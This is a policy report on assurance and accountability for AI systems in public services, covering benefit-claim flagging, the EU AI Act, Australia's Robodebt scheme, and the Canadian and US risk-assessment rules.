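# Assurance for AI in public services: dividing the work among developers, governments, citizens and AI systems

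## What assurance is and who takes part when government uses AI

Public bodies use artificial intelligence to pick out benefit claims for checking, summarise documents, answer questions from the public and, in a few places, carry out steps of a case. A public body is any department, agency, council, police force or health service that uses such a system. Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that lets others judge whether relying on the system is justified. Several parties hold that evidence. The firm that built the system knows what went into it, the public body knows its own cases and staff, audit offices and other outside bodies can demand papers, and the people affected know what happened to them. The system also generates its own records.

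### Assurance and its relatives

ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim here is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a well-defined property, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Benefits offices also use "claim" for a request for money, so the longer term "assurance claim" avoids confusion. For example, "Over the next year the system will flag fewer than one in ten of this agency's correct benefits claims" is an assurance claim because someone could find out that it is false, whereas "The system is fair" is not an assurance claim. An assurance case is a written argument that links an assurance claim to the evidence for it and states what would defeat the claim.

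People can assure only particular statements about a system, not the system in general. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, says in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026) that suppliers must provide AI and security evidence, that it assesses this evidence against security requirements, and that security assurance continues for the life of the contract. This process supports statements about security, but a statement that the same products flag the right people needs different evidence.

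Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* sets justified trust as the goal of assurance, for governments and affected communities as well as the organisations that buy and deploy AI. This wider scope matters more in public services than in commerce, because a benefit claimant cannot go to another provider. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary is also incomplete for public services because it leaves out services operated on an ongoing basis, such as a system that scores new claims every morning. Its definitions therefore fit the purchase of a system better than the years of use that follow.

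Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision and to bear consequences if it was wrong. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places it mainly after the event, even when the forum watches the actor at work. An agency provides assurance when it tests a flagging system on last year's claims and opens the results to an outside checker. The agency's chief executive is being held accountable if they later have to explain to a parliamentary committee why thousands of payments stopped.

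Legal liability is narrower because it covers only obligations that a court can enforce. For example, a court can order the agency to repay a claimant whose benefit it unlawfully stopped. The chief executive, however, may have to answer to the committee even for a decision that broke no law.

People most often confuse assurance with compliance, which means meeting a set of rules. Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) distinguishes compliance audits, which check whether a team has completed the required processes, from technical audits, which examine a system's inputs and outputs. For example, the law might require an impact assessment, a structured record, made before a system is used, of whom it may affect and how. An agency that files the assessment on time has complied, even if nobody has run the system on any of the agency's own cases.

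### What governments use AI for

Scoring and flagging systems rank people or cases for attention. In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers have warned that the selection could still disadvantage some claimants.

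Document work covers sorting letters, summarising evidence and drafting. In October 2026, *DWP's approach to innovation*, a report by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, found that DWP was using AI to produce staff training materials more efficiently. That drafting task doesn't deal with any one person's case. Using the same kind of tool to summarise a claimant's medical letters would be riskier, because a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot notice what it left out.

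The best-documented example of a system that answers the public is a past failure, New York City's MyCity chatbot. It was meant to help business owners with local rules, but it wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, attribute this to the city deploying the chatbot without enough testing on its own subject matter. The chatbot ran on outside firms' general-purpose models, which users can direct to many tasks, but the models' general competence did not extend to New York labour law.

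An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as updating a record, with limited human direction. Few governments have deployed one. Estonia's Bürokratt is an early version. It began as a chatbot with hand-written rules, and Estonia is upgrading it with a large language model so that it can query the state's databases to handle complicated requests. In the long term, Estonia plans for Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different government bodies.

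Two systems with the same use can rest on very different technology, and that difference limits what anyone can check. Rystrøm and colleagues sort public-sector systems into five classes on roughly this basis:

- People write the rules of a *hand-coded* system, so an expert can read them, although thousands of interacting rules may defeat any reader.
- A *glass-box* system learns its rules from data but leaves them open to expert inspection. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families' risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 with a logistic regression, a statistical formula whose weights an auditor can look up.
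- With a *black-box* system, such as a deep neural network, even experts cannot usefully read the learned logic. Auditors have to feed it cases and study the results.
- *General-purpose* systems are black boxes that, in most cases, an outside firm has trained, on data that the public body cannot fully inspect.
- *Agentic* systems act over many steps, so someone has to watch them while they run and be able to step in.

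A rule that is easy to understand can still cause harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. This rule may discriminate against women on maternity leave.

### A benefits agency and its errors

An invented benefits agency illustrates the error terms. It handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 contain a serious error or fraud. The agency has bought a system that flags claims. When the system flags one, the agency pauses payment until a caseworker has looked at the file and decided. This is staff review, in which a public employee examines an AI output, before or after it takes effect, with power to change the result.

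| | System flags the claim | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error or fraud (2,000 claims) | Correct flag | Missed case |
| No serious error or fraud (98,000 claims) | False positive | Correctly left alone |

A false positive is a flag on a claim that contains no serious error or fraud. It is a false positive whether the caseworker clears the claim the same afternoon or two months later, and the claimant's wait begins with the flag. A missed case is a claim with a serious error or fraud that the system does not flag.

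The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those the system should not flag, counting one person per claim. At the agency, that is the number of false positives divided by 98,000. People can easily confuse this with the share of *flags* that are wrong, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of flags. When serious errors are rare, the two figures can differ greatly, and a supplier can truthfully quote the more flattering one.

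The same mistake is easy to make with published statistics. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that under Targeted Case Review, DWP's programme for re-examining Universal Credit claims, the department found 20% of the claims it checked in 2024-25 to be incorrect. The other 80% were correct, but that is a share of the claims reviewed, not a false positive rate. The false positive rate would be the proportion of all correct claims that DWP picked for review, which cannot be worked out from this figure.

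Missed cases are harder to count because nobody opens their files. DWP estimates the national level of error from a random sample of claims, about 12,900 for the year covered by *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. Staff contact each claimant, ask for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details, and assess whether the award is right. A random sample includes claims that no one suspected, so the invented agency could find some of its missed cases in the same way.

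A flag also does not show who caused an error. The UK government's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* classifies wrong claims as fraud, claimant error or official error, which is a mistake by the department. An agency may therefore have paused someone's payments because of its own mistake. Checking caseworkers' decisions is a separate job from checking flags, because a caseworker can also be wrong, and if they refuse a valid claim, the claimant loses the money instead of only waiting for it.

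### What each group can see

The developer builds the model or system and the supplier sells it to the public body; they may be the same firm. They know the training data, the design choices and the failures found in their own tests. Under accountability modelled on product safety, a manufacturer shows, mainly before sale, that a product meets set requirements. This approach depends heavily on what the developer and supplier know. But the supplier of the flagging system cannot see how long people wait while their claims are paused, or whether busy caseworkers agree with every flag. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, concludes that developers must tell deployers the intended uses, and deployers must tell developers about refinements and actual effects.

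Specialist firms that check AI systems told the British government that they lack access to information about those systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists commercial confidentiality and fear of exposing security weaknesses among the likely reasons. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the British public sector depends on a small number of large technology providers. With few alternatives, public bodies may also have little power to insist on evidence.

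Government has three roles. As a user, it has the real claims, the staff, the decisions and their outcomes, all of which the supplier lacks, but it often cannot see inside the system it bought. As a rule-maker, it writes the laws and purchasing guidance and can require the same information from every public body at once, though it knows little about any single case. As an overseer, it examines the using organisation from outside, through a body such as a regulator, an audit office, a parliament or a court. Overseers can demand answers that neither suppliers nor citizens would get, but they have to know what to ask.

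An exchange from October 2026 shows the difficulty. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, meaning traits such as sex, race or disability that equality law covers. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures. Four weeks later, news emerged that DWP was testing AI to select claims for review. Both statements can be true, since a review is not a fraud investigation, but a claimant asked for bank statements might see little difference. In the same reply, DWP restated a commitment to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt activity by the end of 2030-31. The government is writing the rules for checks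 it relies on to save that much money, which is a reason to settle early who has which duties.

Citizens, meaning anyone a public service affects, whatever their nationality, know their own circumstances. A claimant can tell at once that the agency has the wrong address or has counted a partner who moved out, and knows how a pause in payments affected their ability to pay the rent. But claimants usually cannot see that a system flagged them or how it treated everyone else, so one person has little chance of spotting a pattern. Researchers have only begun to collect what claimants know. Targeted Case Review has expanded rapidly since 2022 and will reach millions of people, yet its first empirical study appeared only in 2026. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) drew on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review. So few interviews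 cannot establish how common an experience is, but they can reveal things that no computer log contains, such as whether people understood what the department wanted from them.

Unlike the other participants, AI systems are both the thing under examination and a source of evidence about it. The agency's system can store the input data, score, software version and time for every claim, and an agent can log each action it takes. These records can be more complete than any a caseworker could keep. A language model can also explain its output in plain English, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation is not guaranteed to match the real basis of the output, and that fluent text can look authoritative when it is wrong. For example, the text on a caseworker's screen may give undeclared income as the reason for a flag when the score actually came from a change of address. A log written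 at the time by separate software is better evidence than an explanation the model generates afterwards.

The system is still not an actor in Bovens's sense, because it cannot lose its job or pay compensation. The people and organisations that chose to rely on its flag must therefore answer for a paused claim.

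## Why product-safety accountability covers only part of the problem

The European Union built its AI regulation on its existing product-safety rules for goods such as kettles, lifts and medical devices. Those rules are good for checking whether a product works as its maker promises, but a decision about someone's benefits raises further questions, starting with whether any law allows the agency to make it.

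### How product safety works

EU law requires, in broad terms, that an electric kettle not electrocute or burn a person who uses it properly. This requirement is too general to test directly, so standards bodies write technical standards with specific tests and limits for things like insulation. The EU recognises some of these as harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows one, the authorities presume that the kettle meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

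The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. A kettle manufacturer does this alone by running the tests, compiling a technical file and signing a declaration. A lift manufacturer must also involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do this work. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product to declare that it conforms.

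Once goods are in the shops, market surveillance authorities check them. They can order the manufacturer to correct a fault, stop selling the product or recall the kettles people have already bought. Someone injured by a faulty kettle can also claim compensation. They have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between the two, but not that anyone was careless.

Product-safety accountability suits kettles because kettles of the same model are nearly identical and can cause the same burns in any kitchen. The harm done by a system that flags claims depends much more on where it is used, because agencies differ in which claims they score and what they do with a flag.

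### The same steps in the EU AI Act

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI Act follows this sequence for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets a benefit, or to reduce, stop or reclaim one. The European Commission's *AI Act* uses a benefits applicant as an example of why the law is needed, because it can be hard to find out whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged them. If the invented benefits agency were in the EU, its flagging system would very probably be high-risk.

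Most of the requirements fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. They cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act states them in general terms for every sector and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges that the delay has made compliance harder than expected. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems now start only in December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

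The European Commission's *Article 43* determines which of two conformity assessment routes a system takes. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body. Under paragraph 2, the Act's other listed high-risk uses, including benefits, policing, migration and the courts, follow a route called internal control, which involves no notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its own quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and then checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system match that documentation.

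For the agency's flagging system, the supplier would check its own documentation, and the Act would not require any outsider to assess the system before the agency started using it. If the agency had built the system itself, it would be the provider and would check its own work. The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies, taking account of how well internal control protects people's rights and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. The 2026 amendments did not add this requirement. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they rewrote the paragraph of Article 43 on AI inside other regulated products but left paragraph 2 unchanged.

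The Act's authorities have stronger powers once a system is in use. Lewis and colleagues note that a market surveillance authority that suspects a breach can demand documents and a copy of the code. It can then order corrections or take the system off the market. A substantially modified system also needs a new conformity assessment, although the provider may again carry this out itself.

A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, covers liability for defects in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles an old argument. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by its own update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume that the product was defective where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult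 to prove.

That would help someone injured by a medical AI system. It would rarely help a benefits claimant, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. A claimant who fell two months behind on the rent because of a false positive would have no claim against the supplier under the directive, even if the system was defective.

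### What a public body owes people

A public body that uses AI has obligations that no manufacturer has, though their details vary between countries. The table compares the two kinds of accountability.

| | Product safety | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority for the decision | A firm may sell anything that meets the requirements | An agency may act only where the law gives it the power |
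| Reasons owed to the individual | The manufacturer supplies instructions and warnings to users | The agency generally has to tell the person why it decided as it did |
| Equal treatment | The provider tests the system for bias | The agency answers for unequal treatment in its actual decisions, whatever the tests found |
| Choosing another supplier | A dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere | A claimant has only one benefits agency |
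| Right to a hearing | A buyer can complain, or sue after suffering harm | The person can put their side to someone with the power to change the decision |
| Who pays a fine | The firm and its owners | The public, through taxes or a poorer service |

Legal authority matters most because greater accuracy cannot make up for its absence. Suppose the law allowed the invented agency to pause a payment only after a caseworker had found evidence of a problem. The agency pauses payment as soon as the system flags a claim, so every pause would be unlawful, including those on fraudulent claims. This would be true even if the supplier cut the false positive rate to almost nothing.

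The lack of choice also weakens the market pressure to fix faults. People who get burnt by a kettle stop buying that model, which gives the manufacturer a reason to fix it. But the agency buys the flagging system, and the system harms other people. If it wrongly stops payments, the agency might even see it as a success because it spends less.

Fines show the difference most plainly. The AI Act lets each Member State decide how far its own public authorities can be fined (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter XII*), so a council could be fined in one country for a breach that carries no fine in another. Springlex's *Article 100 Administrative fines on Union institutions, bodies, offices and agencies* allows the European Data Protection Supervisor to fine EU institutions, but the proceeds go into the EU's general budget, which already funds those institutions. A fine on a benefits agency may embarrass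 its managers and attract parliament's attention, but the public pays it, including the claimants the agency wronged.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best test of how much product-safety accountability can cover, because its software largely did what the government wanted. The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and used a simple automated rule, with no machine learning. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement, gives the fullest recent account in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

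Under Robodebt, the Australian government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in a period, and compared this assumed income with what the person had reported while on benefit. If the assumed income was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the government decided they owed a debt, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Officials had previously investigated such differences by asking employers for dated records of earnings, according to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. Robodebt shifted that work to the claimant, who might have left the job years earlier.

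Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The tax office correctly records A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this evenly at A$1,000 a fortnight, which assigns A$13,000 of income to the 13 fortnights when the person was on benefit and earned nothing.

The debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as income rises. If, for simplicity, it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, the averaged income produces an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, when the true overpayment is zero. Averaging also removes A$13,000 of income from the working half of the year, but this doesn't help the person because they weren't claiming then.

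The tax data in this example is accurate, and so is the division. Averaging gives the right income for someone who earns the same amount all year, so a tester who tried only steady earners would have found nothing wrong. But many claimants aren't steady earners. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many claimants don't work standard full-time hours, and that students' academic year doesn't match the tax year.

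Averaging was also unlawful as the sole basis for a debt. Benefit law required the government to use the income people actually received in each fortnight. Government lawyers had raised this problem in late 2014, before the scheme began, and the government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. Beach puts them at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of those people.

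The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, worked out how this had happened. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing with the social services department's advice that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed it. By early March the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer included the warning. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Commission found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal advice had apparently reversed within weeks.

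The Commission also criticised people who kept the scheme going. Alan Tudge, who became minister for human services in 2016, had used information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the evidence indicated that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible, knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept quiet. The Commission found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal.

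Public accountability existed during those years but worked badly. A tribunal that heard benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt, but the government carried on. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the system. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) reports that the Ombudsman found poor testing and training, but also that the system could assess debts correctly. The ability to calculate a debt correctly from complete earnings records is little evidence that the debts the government raised without them were correct.

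The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation too, and that another official, Mark Withnell, misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but did not refer them for prosecution, because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court. It cleared the other four people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Morrison. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. This doesn't overturn the Royal Commission's criticism, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt.

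The inquiry's documents also led to more compensation. A first settlement in 2021 paid about A$112 million. The Royal Commission later published papers that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. With these, the lawyers could argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The second settlement covers some people who became mentally ill after a death to which a Robodebt had contributed. The papers would have mattered little in a product liability claim, because a product can be defective regardless of what anyone knew.

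The scheme has cost the government, and therefore taxpayers, more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), although the original package was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Services Australia expects to begin paying individually assessed claims only in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

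The AI Act probably would not have stopped Robodebt. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't have applied. If the department had instead used machine learning to estimate fortnightly income, it would have been both the provider and the user. The department, which had left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, would then have carried out the conformity assessment itself.

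### Do fundamental rights belong in product law?

Fundamental rights in the EU include privacy, non-discrimination and good administration. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) describes several ways in which product law fits these rights badly. The most practical problem is that almost nobody has experience testing a product for conformity with fundamental rights. Good administration, for example, has no equivalent of the test that measures how much current leaks from a kettle.

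A second objection is that most people who help write the standards come from large multinational companies. Lewis and colleagues, in their study of the Act's structure, say this is because charities, small firms and academics struggle to spare the experts. The standards bodies' guidelines also keep legal compliance out of their specifications, so rights and ethics are left to technical reports that nobody has to follow. If a standard did set how many false positives are acceptable in a benefits system, claimants would probably have had little say in the number.

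The ADAPT Centre researchers also question the Act's legal foundations. Apart from its data protection rules, the Act rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which they take to mean that authorities must weigh most rights protections against the free movement of AI systems. That could matter a great deal in a dispute over whether a country may keep a product out, but it matters less inside a benefits office, because national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights bind the agency anyway.

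Finally, the Act offers little to the people a decision affects. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) studied a system that helps hospital staff manage intensive-care beds. They found that the Act mainly regulates the relationship between providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system. The Act will also require many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it, but that assessment is another document that the agency writes about itself.

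The best argument for the product approach is that it reaches developers. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. For most rights, it is unclear whether someone can use the Charter against a private company. Lewis and colleagues count only four Charter provisions for which the EU's top court has considered this question, and the court ruled that one of them cannot be used this way. The AI Act avoids this problem by placing duties directly on the provider. The invented agency cannot retrain a model it bought, and a court order against the agency would not give it access to the training data. A regulator with power over the supplier could do more.

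Product rules are also meant to provide common tests. Without them, each agency or council has to invent its own questions, and a supplier can answer each one differently. Common tests work for things people can measure, such as error rates, security and the completeness of logs. They can't establish legal authority, which depends on the country's benefits law and on what the agency does with the output. Most of the common tests also won't exist until the standards are ready.

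The third argument is that product rules act before harm occurs. Robodebt shows why this is attractive, since the courts and the Royal Commission reached their conclusions only after the government had taken money from hundreds of thousands of people. But a check before use is worth much less when the provider does it alone. The European Commission could improve this for benefits systems by using its power to require assessment by a notified body. Even then, that body would examine the system against the AI Act's requirements, and would not have to ask which section of the benefits law allows the agency to act on the system's flags.

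The critics are right that product law cannot protect fundamental rights by itself, but it should still cover them. It gives developers the binding duties they need. A public body also needs an independent person, whom it cannot simply ignore, to ask whether it has legal authority for a system before the system starts. Robodebt's lawyers asked in time, but they worked for the government, which did not act on their warning.

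Stronger public accountability also has limits. Carney, a legal scholar, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. One such cause would be the pressure to save money, which the Royal Commission found had filtered down through the departments. Some remedies still cost little. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the Commission wanted the government to publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Robodebt's key rule would have fitted on one line, and anyone who had changed jobs mid-year could have seen its flaw.

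## Deciding whether to use AI and how much assurance it needs

A public body can most easily reject an AI system before it has signed a contract or promised savings to the finance ministry. It should work through the decision in a fixed order, because some answers, such as a lack of legal authority, settle it immediately. Canada, the United States and the European Union have each written rules for part of this work, mostly for judging how risky a system is, which determines how much checking it gets.

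### From a problem to a recorded answer

The invented benefits agency should begin by writing down the decision it wants to improve, without mentioning AI. It could write that it wants to choose which claims a caseworker opens, so that staff find more of the serious errors without delaying more of the correct claims. "Use AI against fraud" is inadequate because no result would count as failure. The agency can then see that its plan also includes a separate decision, to pause payment on every flagged claim. It could drop the pauses and still choose which claims caseworkers open.

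Next, the agency's lawyers have to say whether the law allows each of those decisions. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers at the concept stage of a project. An early legal warning about Robodebt never reached Cabinet, so the lawyers' answer should go into the permanent record in their own words.

If the law allows the plan, the agency compares it with current practice and with a simpler alternative. Caseworkers who opened claims at random would find about 20 serious errors in every 1,000, since 2% of claims contain one. If an AI system finds 80, its supplier can truthfully advertise a fourfold improvement. But if a one-line rule, such as opening every claim where the declared income differs from the employer's figure, finds 70, the AI adds only 10 per 1,000. The agency has to weigh those 10 against the system's price and the extra difficulty of explaining why it flagged a claim.

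Official forms raise this comparison but don't require anyone to make it. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for Employment Insurance, the country's main unemployment benefit. The department ticked "yes" to indicate that it had considered non-automated alternatives. To explain why it preferred automation, it pasted in a paragraph about reducing the backlog that doesn't name any alternative. It gave the same paragraph as its answer to several other questions.

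The agency then lists who could be harmed, starting with people whose payments stop even though their claims are correct, and their children. Underpaid claimants are also harmed if the system steers staff away from their files. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes useful questions, such as which groups will suffer most and what happens to someone the system wrongly includes or overlooks. Claimants' organisations could answer these questions better than officials can, but the Employment Insurance team consulted five kinds of internal office and nobody outside government.

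The agency sets the risk level and records a yes or a no, with reasons, only after these steps. The American rules have a good version of this last step. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development comments in writing on the impact assessment, and a named person reads the comments before signing to accept the risk. The record should also state which alternatives the agency rejected and what finding would reverse the decision. The agency should take the same care with a "no", since another supplier will probably offer the same thing next year.

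### Canada's score

Canadian federal departments use an online questionnaire to set the level of assurance. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The underlying directive was last amended on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

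The risk points add up to a raw score. A department deducts 15% from this score if it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

The maximums below are the real ones, and the agency's scores are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Agency's score |
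|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Raw score | 169 | 95 |

A raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts the flagging system at Level III. If the agency has 61 of 77 safeguard points (79%), it gets no deduction. Suppose it then starts logging every time a caseworker overrides the system, which earned one point in the older version of the questionnaire that Employment and Social Development Canada used. The agency now has 62 points (80.5%), so the deduction applies and lowers the score from 95 to 80.75. That is 48% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level II.

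Before its 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a Level III system to have the approval of the department's most senior official and a human to make the final decision. It required neither at Level II, so the drop in level has large consequences. Keeping a log of caseworkers' overrides could have led to the removal of the requirement for a human to make the final decision, although removing the caseworkers would also call for a new assessment.

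There is a reasonable case for the deduction because it encourages departments to add safeguards. It also can't lower the level of the very worst systems, since one with all 169 points would still score 85% and stay at Level IV. But a department earns safeguard points largely for having a process, whether or not it works, and a single point shouldn't matter this much.

The instructions also require departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, because departments get no credit for a safeguard they can't confirm. But it is a flaw for questions about risk, where not knowing the answer can make a system look safer. For example, a system whose supplier refused to tell the agency who collected the training data could get a lower risk score than one whose supplier disclosed it.

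The assurance required also depends heavily on how a department judges its own effect on people. The Employment Insurance model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the programme can close the recalculations that would make no difference. The department gave it 30 risk points, which meant Level I, and rated the impact on claimants' economic interests as little to none. Yet in the same document, the department reports a 90% rate for identifying claims with no change and admits that in the worst case the model closes the file of someone who is owed more money. Staff do spot checks, and they redo the calculation if the claimant asks. But Level I doesn't require the department to notify claimants, so a person who is owed money may have no reason to ask.

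### The American definition and the European assessment

The United States uses a definition instead of a score. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human is involved in the process. The definition comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises federal agencies' spending and management. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and agencies were still following it in 2026.

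The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding on benefits and detecting fraud against government services. If the hypothetical agency were a US federal agency, its flagging system would be presumed high-impact. An official who disagreed would have to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: test the system before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, arrange human oversight, offer affected people a review or appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless the system is an exempt pilot or the practice has been waived. A pilot is exempt if it is small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer. The officer can also waive a practice for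 a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. A companion memorandum covers purchasing.

M-25-21 does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt, and neither would the EU's AI Act. Canada's directive probably would have. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers rule-based systems that replace or assist an official's judgement, but not plain calculations or rules that come straight from legislation. Robodebt's averaging was a calculation, but no law prescribed it, and it replaced officials' enquiries to employers.

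The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, in Article 27 of the AI Act, applies to systems that the Act's list of uses has already made high-risk, so it doesn't set a risk level itself. As adopted in 2024, the article requires a public body to describe in writing how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what specific harms they risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body then sends the results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't need its approval. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this requirement starts in December 2027.

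Article 27 requires the agency to name the people at risk, who can be hidden when a score combines all the risks into one total. But it doesn't require a comparison with a simpler method. M-25-21 does require agencies to assess the expected benefit against their existing processes, and it encourages them to prefer models that need less data and are easier to explain.

### The American deadline of 3 April 2026

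Federal agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the fullest account of how they did. The news site, which covers US government technology, contacted 28 agencies and read their inventories, the lists of AI uses that each must publish.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
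| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
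| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory |
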